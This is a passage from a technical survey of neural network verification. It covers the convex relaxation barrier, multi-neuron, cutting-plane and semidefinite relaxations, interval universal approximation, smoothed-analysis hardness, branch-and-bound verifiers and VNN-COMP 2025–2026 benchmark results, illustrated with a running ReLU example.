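The same thing happens in every maximum-cut network g_G. If the graph has m edges, the triangle relaxation always gives the bound m, because it lets every ReLU output ½ when all inputs are ½. This bound is exact for a bipartite graph. For a graph with 100 vertices and an edge between every two of them, the triangle bound is 4,950 and the interval bound is 9,900, while the largest cut has only 2,500 edges. The triangle bound doesn't depend on how the edges are arranged, although their arrangement is what makes maximum cut hard.

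In deeper networks, errors in one layer also affect the next. Suppose another ReLU computes max(0, g − 2.5). Its true output is always 0, since g never exceeds 2. With the bound g ≤ 3, however, the verifier computes an input range of −2.5 to 0.5, so it treats this ReLU as undecided and allows an output of up to 0.5.

### One limit for many verifiers

By 2019 researchers had derived many fast verifiers in different ways. Salman and colleagues showed that many of them, including interval methods, Fast-Lin, CROWN and DeepPoly, approximate the same problem, which is to optimise the output after relaxing each neuron separately. Any convex set that contains the graph of a ReLU between l and u must also contain the triangle. The best bound this group can reach, called the convex relaxation barrier, is therefore the one from the triangle linear program, using the tightest limits l and u that the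 same method can produce for every neuron.

Another group of verifiers seemed to avoid the barrier. They keep each ReLU exact but let its input z differ from the value the previous layer supplies, with a penalty per unit of difference. Any choice of penalties gives a valid bound, so the verifier looks for the penalties that give the best one. This search is called the dual problem.

In the running example, we can set every price to ½. A ReLU that should receive v but receives z then contributes

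max(0, z) + (v − z)/2.

The six values of v come in opposite pairs, so they add up to 0. Each ReLU then contributes max(0, z) − z/2, which equals |z|/2 and is at most ½, so the total is again at most 3. Salman and colleagues proved that, for ReLU and other common activation functions, the best bound from the dual problem always equals the best bound from relaxing neurons one at a time.

### How large the gap is on trained networks

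A theoretical limit might not matter if trained networks stayed far from it, so Salman and colleagues computed the best bound by solving linear programs for every neuron. They estimated that verifying ten images on a network with 10,000 neurons would require about 100,000 linear programs, or 11 days of computation at ten seconds each. Their experiments used a cluster of 1,000 machines and took more than 22 years of processor time.

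They tested MNIST and CIFAR-10 classifiers that they had trained in three ways. Normal training only rewards correct answers. Adversarial training uses images that an attack has altered. Certified training, for which they used Wong and Kolter's method, directly improves the bound a fast verifier can prove.

One experiment measured the robust error, the share of test images that the network gets wrong either as given or after some allowed change. An attack gives a lower bound, since every successful attack proves a mistake, and a verifier gives an upper bound by counting every image it fails to certify. Salman and colleagues also ran an exact solver with a time limit of one hour. When it ran out of time, it gave only a range for the robust error. The table shows results for MNIST networks with two hidden layers of 100 neurons. The second column gives the largest change allowed to any pixel,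 on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Training | Allowed change | Attack (at least) | Exact solver | Best single-neuron bound (at most) | Fast method (at most) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0.03 | 20.4% | 20.4–48.7% | 65.7% | 75.9% |
| Adversarial | 0.03 | 4.2% | 4.2–5.8% | 10.0% | 13.4% |
| Adversarial | 0.1 | 15.9% | 16.3–34.4% | 61.6% | 71.3% |
| Certified | 0.1 | 13.4% | 14.5% | 17.2% | 18.3% |

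In the third row, the best single-neuron bound certifies only 38.4% of the images, although the exact solver proved that at least 65.6% are robust. So at least 27 of every 100 images are robust, but no verifier in this group can certify them. Computing the best bound takes far more computation than the fast method, yet it certifies only about 10 more images per 100. On the network with certified training, even the fast method comes within 4 percentage points of the true value.

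The other experiment measured the robustness radius around ten images from each dataset. Here are the average results for MNIST networks with 100 neurons in each hidden layer:

| Hidden layers | Training | Fast method | Best single-neuron bound | Attack | Attack divided by best bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Normal | 0.014 | 0.016 | 0.028 | 1.8 |
| 9 | Normal | 0.011 | 0.014 | 0.031 | 2.2 |
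| 2 | Adversarial | 0.042 | 0.044 | 0.081 | 1.9 |
| 9 | Adversarial | 0.019 | 0.025 | 0.095 | 3.7 |
| 2 | Certified | 0.082 | 0.085 | 0.118 | 1.4 |
| 9 | Certified | 0.068 | 0.074 | 0.104 | 1.4 |

For all the MNIST networks with normal or adversarial training, the certified radii were 1.5 to 5 times smaller than the changes that attacks found. For CIFAR-10, they were about 1.5 to 2 times smaller. The wider gap for the deeper networks fits the idea that errors build up from layer to layer, but ten images are too few to confirm it.

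This second experiment can't separate the effects of weak verifiers from those of weak attacks, because an attack may miss the nearest violation. The robust-error results don't have this problem, because the exact solver bounds the true value from both sides.

### A limit that needs no assumption

NP-hardness limits every algorithm, but only in the worst case and only if P ≠ NP. The convex relaxation barrier limits only methods that relax neurons one at a time, but it needs no unproved assumption and applies to individual networks. For the six-ReLU network that computes g, no such method can prove an upper bound below 3, however long it runs. Other verifiers can do better. For example, checking the eight corners of the box proves g ≤ 2.

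The two limits are related, because a relaxation that was exact on every maximum-cut network would solve maximum cut in polynomial time. Since maximum cut is NP-hard, we should expect a gap on some of these networks unless P = NP. The calculation for g gives an explicit example of a gap.

A convex relaxation can be tight enough to leave no gap. The tightest relaxation of a whole network is the smallest convex set that contains all its input-output pairs. Each point in this set is a weighted average of real pairs, so its output can't exceed the network's largest output. Maximising over the set would therefore give exactly 2 for g. But as *The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited* (2020) notes, finding the tightest relaxation is no easier than verifying the network, so most methods relax smaller parts, such as single neurons.

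Rewriting the network to compute the same function differently does not always help either. For example, the larger of two numbers can be written as max(x₁, x₂) = x₂ + max(0, x₁ − x₂). When both inputs are between 0 and 1, intervals give an upper bound of 2 and the triangle relaxation gives 1.5, but the true maximum is 1. Baader, Müller and colleagues (2023), in *Expressivity of ReLU-Networks under Convex Relaxations*, proved that for every finite ReLU network that computes this function, the triangle relaxation gives an inexact bound on some box. They found this surprising because the function is easy to bound by hand. It never decreases when an input increases, so its smallest and largest values on a box lie at two known corners.

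Verifiers can get past the barrier by splitting the problem into cases, as exact search does, or by relaxing several neurons together. Joint relaxation gives tighter bounds but takes much longer, according to *Neural Network Verification using Partial Multi-Neuron Relaxation* (2026). The barrier also does not rule out training networks that are easy to certify. In *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models*, Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018) trained networks on which even interval arithmetic gives tight bounds.

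## Can a better relaxation or a specially built network remove the barrier?

The triangle relaxation gives an upper bound of 3 on the running example, g = |x₁ − x₂| + |x₂ − x₃| + |x₁ − x₃|, whose true maximum is 2, because it treats each ReLU separately. Some verifiers reduce such errors with relaxations that link several neurons. It also helps to build or train networks on which even a crude relaxation is accurate. Neither approach gives exact bounds in general.

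### Relaxing several neurons together

A multi-neuron relaxation approximates a group of ReLUs from the same layer by the smallest convex set that contains every combination of inputs and outputs the group can produce. *Expressiveness of Multi-Neuron Convex Relaxations in Neural Network Certification* (Mao, Zhang and Vechev, 2026) traces the idea to k-ReLU, a 2019 method by Singh and colleagues that handles up to k undecided ReLUs at a time.

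Let yᵢⱼ be the output of max(0, xᵢ − xⱼ). The triangle relaxation allows all six outputs in the running example to be ½ when every input is ½. Grouping the ReLUs in pairs still gives a bound of 3, because it allows the same values. For y₁₂ and y₂₃, the inputs (1, 0, 1) and (0, 1, 0) average to (½, ½, ½), and each output averages to ½ over these two inputs. A similar pair of inputs exists for any two of the six ReLUs.

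Groups of three are enough. The positive parts of x₁ − x₂, x₂ − x₃ and x₃ − x₁ add up to the difference between the largest and smallest input, so

y₁₂ + y₂₃ + y₃₁ ≤ 1.

The other three ReLUs satisfy the same inequality, and adding the two gives g ≤ 2, which is exact.

Larger networks can need much larger groups. For example, the largest cut of a ring of 101 vertices has 100 edges. Any group of up to 100 ReLUs leaves out at least one edge, and without that edge the ring is bipartite. The averaging trick then works for the whole group, so the bound stays at 101 for all such groups.

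The computation required grows quickly with the size of the groups. A layer with 100 undecided ReLUs contains 161,700 groups of three, and a group of k ReLUs can have 2ᵏ activation patterns. Practical methods therefore use only some of the groups. PRIMA, which Müller and colleagues published in 2022, also approximates the convex sets instead of computing them exactly.

### Cutting planes

The inequality y₁₂ + y₂₃ + y₃₁ ≤ 1 is a cutting plane. It holds for all values the network can produce but excludes some points that the relaxation allows. A verifier can add cutting planes one at a time, without computing the convex set for a whole group.

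*The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited* introduced a method based on cutting planes that involve only one ReLU but use each of its inputs separately. For example, the larger of two inputs x₁ and x₂ is x₂ + c, where c = max(0, x₁ − x₂). If both inputs lie between 0 and 1, the triangle relaxation, which uses only the difference x₁ − x₂, gives an upper bound of 1.5 on the larger input. The inequality c ≤ 1 − x₂ also holds for all these inputs, and it gives the exact bound of 1. A neuron with many inputs can have exponentially many such inequalities, but an algorithm can find a violated one in linear time, so the verifier adds only those it needs.

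GCP-CROWN, published in 2022, accepts cutting planes that link neurons in different layers. It gets them from a mixed-integer solver, which adds to the running time.

Ferrari and colleagues showed how to use multi-neuron inequalities in linear bound propagation. Since 1 − y₁₂ − y₂₃ − y₃₁ is never negative, adding any non-negative multiple of it to g gives a valid upper bound. If we add this expression and its counterpart for the other three ReLUs, each with multiplier 1, the variables cancel and the bound is 2. In general, the verifier adjusts the multipliers together with the slopes. *Clip-and-Verify* (2025) describes how leading verifiers combine bound propagation with branch and bound, where tighter bounds mean fewer cases to check. Ferrari and colleagues' verifier improved certified accuracy by up to 28% on the most difficult networks they tested.

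### Semidefinite relaxations

A ReLU can also be described with a product. The conditions

y ≥ 0, y ≥ z, y(y − z) = 0

hold exactly when y = max(0, z). *Interior-Point Vanishing Problem in Semidefinite Relaxations for Neural Network Verification* (2025) explains how to turn this description into a relaxation, an approach that Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang introduced in 2018. We replace every product of two variables with a new variable and arrange the new variables in a matrix. All the constraints are then linear. The new variables no longer have to be true products, but the matrix must be positive semidefinite, which means that the value it assigns to the square of any linear expression is never negative.

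In the running example, q₁₂ is the value the relaxation assigns to (x₁ − x₂)², and q₂₃ and q₁₃ are defined similarly. With z = x₁ − x₂, the product condition says that the square of y₁₂ − z/2 is q₁₂/4, so y₁₂ is at most (z + √q₁₂)/2. Adding the corresponding bound for y₂₁ gives y₁₂ + y₂₁ ≤ √q₁₂. The square of x₁ + x₂ + x₃ − 3/2 can't be negative, which limits q₁₂ + q₂₃ + q₁₃ to 9/4. The best bound on g is therefore 3·√(3/4), or about 2.6. The semidefinite program for maximum cut gave 2.25 because it also uses the fact that g is largest at a corner of the box.

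The number of matrix entries grows with the square of the number of neurons, so a network with 10,000 neurons needs about 100 million. *SDP-CROWN* (2025) avoids a matrix this large for input changes of limited Euclidean length. It adds some of the information from the semidefinite relaxation to linear bound propagation, and its bounds are close to the semidefinite ones on networks with over 65,000 neurons.

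In 2022, Brown and colleagues showed that the relaxation's bound becomes exact under a stronger condition, which requires the matrix to be completely positive. This means that it equals BBᵀ for some matrix B with no negative entries. Testing whether a matrix is completely positive is NP-hard, so the doubly non-negative relaxation keeps two easier requirements: the matrix must be positive semidefinite and have no negative entries. The second requirement prevents the relaxation from assigning a negative value to the product of two ReLU outputs, which the ordinary semidefinite relaxation can do even though neither output is ever negative.

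Zhang, Papalia and colleagues (2026), in *(DNN)^2*, look for a way to solve this relaxation with less computation. They write the n × n matrix as YYᵀ, where Y has two columns. This reduces the number of unknowns from about n² to 2n. But the new problem is not convex, so a solver may stop at a local optimum that is not a valid bound. They therefore search for a certificate that the solution is globally optimal.

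On 100 random networks with two inputs and ten hidden neurons, the method matched the exact answer in 95% of cases. The certificate search never accepted a suboptimal solution. However, the search solves a semidefinite program as large as the original, so the complete method does not yet scale. A standard solver for the full relaxation ran out of memory on a network with only 11 hidden layers of 11 neurons. Zhang and colleagues leave open whether the relaxation remains nearly exact on larger, trained networks.

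The table compares the relaxations on the running example.

| Relaxation | Bound on g | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Triangle | 3 | One linear program |
| Cutting planes for single ReLUs | 3 | Up to exponentially many inequalities per ReLU |
| Pairs of ReLUs | 3 | 15 pairs |
| Semidefinite | 2.6 | A matrix of all products |
| Doubly non-negative | 2.6 | The same matrix, with an extra condition on each entry |
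| Groups of three ReLUs | 2 (exact) | 20 groups |

The extra conditions of the doubly non-negative relaxation make no difference here, because a matrix that gives 2.6 has no negative entries.

### The universal convex barrier

If a network has one hidden layer, relaxing all its ReLUs together gives exact bounds, because the output is a linear function of their values. Mao and colleagues proved that this fails for deeper networks. Their proof uses a network like the following one, with a single input x between −1 and 1:

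u₁ = max(0, x + 1), u₂ = max(0, x)

f(x) = 2|u₁ − 1| + 2|u₂ − ½|.

The absolute values form a second hidden layer of four ReLUs. The true minimum of f is 1, which it reaches at x = 0, for example.

The first layer outputs (0, 0) at x = −1 and (2, 1) at x = 1. Any convex set that contains these two points also contains their midpoint, (1, ½), even though no input produces it. At the midpoint the second layer gives f = 0, so the lower bound is 0. The constraints for the second layer can't exclude the midpoint, because they relate only that layer's inputs and outputs and must hold for every point that the first layer's relaxation allows. Multiplying the output weights by 1,000 increases the error to 1,000.

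A relaxation that covers several consecutive layers at once can solve this example, but it fails if we add enough layers. Suppose we insert many layers between u and f that only copy u₁ and u₂. If the relaxation can't span all the copies, it can't link x directly to f, and the midpoint remains. Mao and colleagues show that this construction defeats any relaxation that covers a fixed fraction, less than 1, of the layers. For a relaxation that covers 99% of them, their formula gives a network with 600 layers, counting affine maps and ReLUs separately.

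Mao and colleagues call this limit the universal convex barrier and extend it to other activation functions, such as tanh. The limit holds whether or not P = NP. Relaxing all the layers together would be exact but no easier than verifying the network. The theorem does not show how large the errors are on typical networks. A verifier could remove the copying layers before it starts, but this would not help with the original example if the verifier relaxes one layer at a time.

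Mao and colleagues propose two ways to recover exact bounds. One is to copy the inputs into extra neurons in every hidden layer, so that the last layer's relaxation can relate the output to the original input. With d inputs, this takes d extra neurons per layer, so their number is polynomial.

Copying the input is not enough for f, however. The value u₁ is already a copy of x, shifted by 1, and the relaxation still allows (1, ½). Adding another copy to the second layer doesn't change this. A different modification does work. The network

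1 + max(0, f(x) − 1)

equals f on the whole interval, and even interval arithmetic proves that it is at least 1. So a network with an exact bound exists, as the theorem states, but to build this one we have to know the minimum already.

The second way is to split the input region. If we split the interval at x = 0, the first layer maps each half to a line segment. Averages of points on a segment stay on it, so the relaxation no longer includes the midpoint (1, ½), and both halves give the exact minimum of 1. In general, the bounds are exact if every layer maps each part of the region to a convex set. One part for each activation pattern is always enough, but there can be exponentially many patterns.

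### Building networks for interval arithmetic

Networks that compute the same function can be very different to verify. Baader, Mirman and Vechev (2019), in *Universal Approximation with Certified Networks*, illustrate this with a function that is 1 up to x = 0, falls to 0 at x = 1 and stays there. Two ways to compute it are

1 − max(0, x) + max(0, x − 1) and max(0, 1 − max(0, x)).

For x between 0 and 2, interval arithmetic gives a range of −1 to 2 for the first formula and the exact range, 0 to 1, for the second.

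For every continuous function on a closed, bounded region and any tolerance δ > 0, some ReLU network approximates the function and has interval bounds within δ of the function's true minimum and maximum on every box in the region. This theorem is called interval universal approximation.

The proof divides the function's range into thin horizontal slices and builds a small network for each. Each network outputs 1 where the function is well above its slice and 0 where it is well below. The output stays between 0 and 1, so a slice can't add more than its own height to the error. On any box, at most four slices contribute to the error, two near the minimum and two near the maximum. If the slices are thin enough, the total error is below δ.

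*Interval Universal Approximation for Neural Networks* (Wang, Albarghouthi and colleagues, 2020) extended the theorem to most common activation functions. Each slice network adds up "bumps", which are functions close to 1 on one box of a grid and close to 0 away from it. With m inputs, the paper's construction uses 4m + 2 ReLUs per bump, compared with 10m − 3 in the original.

The main problem is the number of bumps. A grid with ten steps per input has 10 billion cells for ten inputs and 10⁷⁸⁴ cells for a small image with 784 pixels. A smaller network may exist for a given function, but finding it is hard in general, because even approximating a network's largest output is NP-hard. Wang and colleagues prove a similar hardness result for approximating the whole output range. If we could quickly convert every network into an equivalent one with tight interval bounds, one run of interval arithmetic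 would approximate that range, so no polynomial-time conversion exists unless P = NP.

### Approximate and exact bounds

The approximation theorem seems to conflict with *The Fundamental Limits of Interval Arithmetic for Neural Networks* (Mirman, Baader and Vechev, 2021), which considers a classifier whose output should be negative at −2 and 2 and positive at 0. The points are 2 apart, so an ideal classifier, such as 1 − |x|, is robust around each of them for every radius below 1. But when this function is written as 1 − max(0, x) − max(0, −x), interval arithmetic gives it a lower bound of 1 − 2r for x between −r and r, so it proves robustness around 0 only for radii below ½.

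Other networks do better, but none allows a proof for every radius below 1. Any ideal classifier must output 0 at both −1 and 1, where the label changes. Mirman and colleagues prove that, for any such network, there is an interval strictly between −1 and 1 on which interval arithmetic gives an output range that includes 0, so it can't prove that the output is positive there.

For the triangle relaxation, Baader and colleagues proved the corresponding limit that no finite ReLU network computing max(x₁, x₂) has exact bounds on every box. They zoom in on a point where x₁ = x₂ until each nearby ReLU either never switches or switches exactly on that line. In that small area, they can replace the network with x₂ + max(0, x₁ − x₂) without loosening the relaxation. On a square with side ε, the upper bound for this formula is too high by ε/2.

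These limits are compatible with the approximation theorem because ε can be tiny. A larger network can confine the failures to smaller squares, where the errors are also smaller, but no finite network can eliminate the failures entirely. The theorem requires only that errors stay below a tolerance chosen in advance, and it allows the network to differ slightly from the target function.

The same reasoning applies to the three points. On the interval from −r to r, the smallest value of 1 − |x| is 1 − r. A network with a tolerance of 0.01 can therefore be proved to have a positive output for every radius below 0.99. Proving robustness for radii closer to 1 requires a smaller tolerance and usually a larger network.

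With only one input, better relaxations make exact bounds possible for more functions. Baader and colleagues show that interval bounds suffice for monotone piecewise linear functions, and the triangle relaxation for convex ones. Relaxing a whole layer together suffices for every piecewise linear function of one input.

### What certified training gains and loses

In practice, researchers use certified training, usually with bounds from interval arithmetic, to obtain networks that are easy to verify. These networks are less accurate than ordinary ones.

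On CIFAR-10, the best certified network that Baader, Mirman and Vechev cited in 2019 classified 49.5% of the test images correctly and was provably robust on 32.0% when each pixel could change by up to 8/255 of its range. Networks without certified training exceeded 95% accuracy. Other networks had resisted attacks on more than half of the images, but without a proof of robustness. By 2021, according to Mirman and colleagues, the best certified result was 60.5% for a smaller change of 2/255, while ordinary accuracy was still above 95%.

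Training with intervals has usually produced better networks than training with tighter relaxations, though one might expect the opposite. Baader and colleagues cite an explanation from Jovanović and colleagues (2022), who found that tighter relaxations make the training objective harder to optimise. Intervals make it easier to optimise, but they restrict the weights so much that the network is less accurate. The approximation theorem implies that accurate networks with tight interval bounds exist if the task has a robust solution, but they may be too large or too hard to find.

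Mao and colleagues suggest training with multi-neuron relaxations, which researchers had used to verify certified networks but not to train them. These relaxations can bound more functions exactly, but they take more computation, and training has to recompute the bounds at every step.

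## Do trained networks behave like the worst case?

Every hardness proof so far relies on a network that someone designed to encode a formula, a graph or a Turing machine. Trained networks are not designed this way, so they might avoid the worst case. A 2026 theorem shows that small random changes to the weights do not alone make verification easy, even though they might destroy the exact relations between weights that the designed networks depend on. Whether training makes verification easy has to be tested by experiment. Verifiers now solve most competition problems, but these involve either small networks or small input regions.

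### Hardness that survives random noise

Smoothed analysis is a compromise between worst-case and average-case analysis. An adversary chooses a problem, random noise changes every number in it slightly, and we average the running time over the noise. Spielman and Teng used this approach in 2004 to explain why the simplex algorithm for linear programs is fast in practice although some inputs make it very slow. With a little noise added to those inputs, the algorithm is fast on average.

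Soltanalian added small random noise to every weight and bias of a ReLU network and proved that, unless NP is contained in BPP, no sound and complete verifier runs in expected polynomial time for every starting network. The noise is independent and Gaussian, with a standard deviation of 2⁻¹¹, or about 0.0005, and the noisy values are rounded to finite binary fractions. BPP is the class of problems that a randomised algorithm can solve in polynomial time with a small chance of error, and most researchers believe that it does not contain NP. The theorem holds even for networks with one hidden layer, at most three inputs per ReLU and original weights between −1 and 1.

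The proof turns a 3-SAT formula into a network with four ReLUs per clause. For the clause (a or b or not c), let L be the average of a, b and 1 − c. The clause contributes

⅔ · [max(0, a − ½) + max(0, b − ½) + max(0, ½ − c)] − max(0, L − ⅓)

to the output. The first three ReLUs reward true parts of the clause, and the fourth cancels the surplus when more than one part is true.

| Input (a, b, c) | First three ReLUs | Fourth ReLU | Contribution |
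|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 1, 1) | ⅓ | 0 | ⅓ |
| (1, 1, 0) | 1 | ⅔ | ⅓ |
| (0, 0, 1) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (½, ½, ½) | 0 | ⅙ | −⅙ |

A true clause therefore contributes ⅓ and a false one contributes 0. If the best assignment leaves u of the m clauses false, the largest output is (m − u)/3, even when inputs can be fractional.

An ordinary reduction would only distinguish u = 0 from u ≥ 1, which changes the output by ⅓. In a large network, the combined noise in thousands of weights could easily exceed this difference. Soltanalian therefore starts from a theorem of Håstad, which implies that it is NP-hard to distinguish satisfiable formulas from those in which every assignment leaves at least a tenth of the clauses false. The largest output is m/3 in the first case and at most 3m/10 in the second, so a threshold of 19m/60 is at least m/60 away from the largest output in either case.

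This margin grows with the number of clauses, m, but so does the effect of the noise, since the network has up to 14m + 4 weights and biases. The proof works because the margin is about 0.017m, while the noise moves the output by at most about 0.009m on average, even at the input it affects most. Large deviations from this average are very unlikely because the noise in each weight is independent. The probability that the noise changes the correct answer is at most e^(−m/8), which is below 10⁻⁵⁴ for 1,000 clauses. A fast verifier for noisy networks would therefore give a fast randomised algorithm for an NP-hard problem, which would build the network, add the noise and run the verifier.

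Soltanalian also checked numerically how much the growing margin matters. He measured the noise level at which his bound still guaranteed the right answer half of the time, for networks of 1 to 128 identical blocks. This level stayed between 0.0011 and 0.0012 when the margin was proportional to the number of blocks, but fell from about 0.0012 to 0.0000085 when the margin was fixed.

The theorem's main limit is that the starting network is still adversarial. Noise of 0.0005 barely changes weights such as ⅓ and 1, so the noisy network still encodes the formula, whereas training does not start from a formula. Soltanalian notes that the theorem does not predict how long verifiers take on trained networks, and that it does not rule out fast algorithms when training produces large margins or when few ReLUs are undecided.

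Cryptographic results also show that, under standard assumptions, an adversary can build some networks with flaws that no efficient test detects.

### How branch and bound works in practice

The strongest complete verifiers use branch and bound. *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts* (Elsaleh, Davis and colleagues, 2026) describes the search as a tree that starts from the original problem. At each node, the verifier bounds the network's output with a convex relaxation. If the bound rules out a violation, the verifier closes that branch. If it finds a violating input, it reports the input and stops. Otherwise, it splits the problem on an undecided ReLU, as in the proof trees described earlier. The verifier has proved the property once every branch is closed.

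Splitting a ReLU removes its relaxation error. It can also narrow the ranges of other neurons and determine whether some of them are active or inactive. When a network has only a few inputs, many verifiers split the input box instead, since smaller boxes also give narrower ranges.

The verifier α,β-CROWN has won every VNN-COMP since 2021. It includes the split conditions directly in linear bound propagation, so it does not have to solve a linear program at each node. According to *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*, this lets a graphics processor (GPU) bound up to hundreds of thousands of open branches at once.

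The number of parameters mainly affects the time needed to compute one bound, which grows polynomially. The number of bounds the verifier may need can grow exponentially with the number of undecided ReLUs, because U undecided ReLUs allow up to 2ᵁ cases.

In the running example, g = |x₁ − x₂| + |x₂ − x₃| + |x₁ − x₃|, the difficulty of proving a bound depends on the input region. On the whole box, all six ReLUs are undecided. Now suppose each input stays within 0.1 of its value at the point (0.2, 0.9, 0.5). Then x₁ is at most 0.3, x₃ lies between 0.4 and 0.6, and x₂ is at least 0.8. Since x₁ < x₃ < x₂ throughout this region, every ReLU is decided and g equals 2x₂ − 2x₁. Its maximum is 2 · 1.0 − 2 · 0.1 = 1.8, which proves g ≤ 2 without any splits.

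One can also make a network harder to verify without changing its output. If z always lies between 1 and 3, then max(0, z) is a decided ReLU. But it equals

2 + max(0, z − 2) − max(0, 2 − z),

which contains two undecided ones. A tool called Relusplitter makes changes of this general kind to create harder test problems. In the 2026 competition, two verifiers solved all 120 problems in a benchmark that mixes such networks with their originals, but PyRAT, which came third overall, solved only 94.

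### ACAS Xu as a yardstick

The ACAS Xu networks, which have about 13,000 parameters each, are useful for measuring progress because they have not changed since 2017. VNN-COMP uses 186 problems based on the ten original properties, four of which apply to all 45 networks. The original verification times ranged from seconds to days, and some runs never finished.

In 2026 the time limit was 116 seconds per problem. Ladner and colleagues report that three verifiers solved all 186 problems, proving 139 properties and finding violations of the other 47. PyRAT settled each of the first 45 problems in under three seconds. Part of the improvement comes from faster hardware, since all three ran on a GPU and the original verifier did not. But nnenum, which ran on ordinary processors, also proved all 139 true properties.

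Without splits, the deliberately basic entry SuperSimple proved only 54 of the 139 true properties. It first searches for violations with an attack and then tries linear bound propagation once on the whole region.

The competition also included new problems about the old networks. Fifty of them concerned monotonicity, which requires a larger input to give a larger output. Four verifiers found violations in all 50.

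### What verifiers solved in 2025 and 2026

*The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner et al., 2025) reports that α,β-CROWN solved 2,575 problems in the main track, proving 1,493 properties and finding violations of 1,082. Across both tracks, the benchmark networks ranged from about a hundred parameters to 138 million, and from one input to 1.2 million.

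In 2026, the main track had 24 benchmarks with 3,373 problems. α,β-CROWN solved 3,164 of them, or 94%, using one GPU with 24 GB of memory. Vibecheck, which researchers at Stony Brook University built in two months with the AI coding tool Claude Code, solved 92%. PyRAT solved 79%. We can't measure progress by comparing these totals with those from 2025, when the main track had only 16 benchmarks.

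A problem counts as solved whether the verifier proves the property or finds a violation, and more than a third of α,β-CROWN's answers in 2026 were violations. The table shows its results on eight benchmarks, with the time limit averaged where it varied between problems.

| Benchmark | Parameters | Inputs | Time limit | Proved | Violated | Unsolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 5 | 116 s | 139 | 47 | 0 |
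| Drone stability | 275 | 6 | 27 s | 68 | 12 | 0 |
| Sentence classifiers | 4,000 | 30 | 20 s | 418 | 662 | 0 |
| VGG-16 (photographs) | 138 million | 150,528 | 20 min | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| TinyImageNet (photographs) | 3.6 million | 9,408 | 100 s | 139 | 38 | 23 |
| CIFAR-100 (photographs) | 2.5–3.8 million | 3,072 | 100 s | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| Vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 | 100 s | 123 | 0 | 77 |
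| Traffic signs | 0.9–1.8 million | 2,700–12,288 | 480 s | 0 | 36 | 9 |

Parameter counts predict these results poorly. Four verifiers proved at least 15 of the 18 properties of VGG-16, the largest network. Only two proved any of the 68 true properties of the drone network, which has 275 parameters. The time limits explain part of this difference, but the types of property also differ. The VGG-16 problems allow small changes to a given photograph, in some cases to a single pixel. The drone problems cover a range of flight states and require proving that the controller always steers the drone towards a stable one.

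A benchmark of two-level lattice networks gives similar evidence. These networks have only two inputs and up to 67 million parameters, although many of the weights are zero. Five verifiers solved all 32 problems. This fits the theory, since verification takes polynomial time for lattice networks with a fixed number of inputs.

No verifier proved any property of the traffic-sign networks, which are binarised, meaning they reduce many of their numbers to +1 or −1. α,β-CROWN found violations in 36 of the 45 problems, and the other 9 may be safe or unsafe.

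The competition includes networks built from the hardness proof. For the SAT ReLU benchmark, Edoardo Manino generated 100 random 3-SAT formulas with up to 100 variables, half of them satisfiable, and translated them into networks with gadgets like those in the Reluplex paper. Four verifiers solved every problem. This is consistent with NP-hardness, because random formulas of this size are easy for modern solvers. Other verifiers were much better at finding violations than at proving safety. NNV and n2v each found all 50 violations but proved none of the 50 safe networks safe.

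### How the choice of problems affects the results

The share of problems solved depends heavily on how organisers and participants choose the problems. The CIFAR-100 and vision-transformer benchmarks exclude images that simple bound propagation can certify, so the results understate how many ordinary images a verifier can handle. However, developers have had years to tune their tools to ACAS Xu and several other benchmarks.

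In a benchmark on certified training, Konstantin Kaulen trained six image classifiers to be easy to certify and ran α,β-CROWN on 10,000 test images for each, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. Only 5% of the 60,000 runs timed out.

For the competition, Kaulen selected 60 of these problems, including 18 that had taken between 100 and 1,000 seconds and 18 that had timed out. α,β-CROWN solved only 38 of the 60, or 63%.

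In the full set of runs, difficulty also varied with network width and training. For CIFAR-10 with pixel changes of up to 2/255, 6.6% of the runs timed out on the standard network and 14.3% on a wider one. Only 1.3% timed out on each of the two networks trained for changes of up to 8/255. But those networks classified 57% to 58% of the test images correctly, compared with 84% to 85% for the first two.

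Some reported successes may also be wrong. ACT reported that all 200 vision-transformer problems were safe, while the next best verifier proved 123. The benchmark excludes nearly all images for which an attack could find a violation, so it is unlikely to expose a false claim of safety. On other benchmarks, ACT gave ten answers that were incorrect or lacked a valid counterexample, so its 200 safety results need an independent check.

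### More memory and less repeated work

Larger networks also need more memory to verify, because the verifier has to store the bounds as well as the weights. *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* adapts two techniques for training large models to split the memory load between two GPUs.

Tensor parallelism splits the weights and the coefficients of the linear bounds across GPUs. For a network with a hidden layer of 262,144 neurons, it reduced peak memory from 26.8 GB to 13.5 GB per GPU. But in deeper networks it has to use interval arithmetic for some intermediate bounds. The resulting bounds were still sound, but on a six-layer network they differed from the single-GPU bounds by up to 792.

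Fully sharded data parallelism splits only the weights across GPUs and reassembles them one layer at a time. It gives exactly the same bounds as a single GPU and reduced peak memory by 34% to 39% on wide networks. During branch and bound, however, the adjustable slopes for individual neurons take up most of the memory, and this technique does not split them. Both techniques lower memory use, but neither reduces the number of cases to check.

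Other work tries to avoid repeating the same search across related problems. For example, a verifier may test many regions around the same input to find a robustness radius. Elsaleh and colleagues store each conflict, a combination of active and inactive ReLUs that cannot lead to a violation. A conflict remains valid when the next problem has a smaller input region or a stricter definition of a violation.

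In the running example, suppose a violation means g ≥ 2.5. If the ReLUs that receive x₁ − x₂, x₂ − x₃ and x₃ − x₁ are all active, the three inputs must be equal and g is 0. The verifier can store this combination as a conflict. On any smaller box, once a branch makes two of these ReLUs active, the verifier can use a SAT solver to infer that the third must be inactive. Elsaleh and colleagues added this method to Marabou and tested it on three tasks, with speedups of up to 1.9 times.

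Before the search begins, Davis and Wu (2026), in *Learning Lookahead Lemmas for Neural Network Verification*, set each undecided ReLU first to active and then to inactive, and compute quick bounds for both cases. If one case is impossible, they fix the ReLU in the other state. If a case forces another ReLU into one state, they record the implication. They use these implications to shorten conflicts, since a conflict that mentions fewer ReLUs rules out more branches. Adding this method to Marabou and α,β-CROWN let them prove up to 34% more properties.

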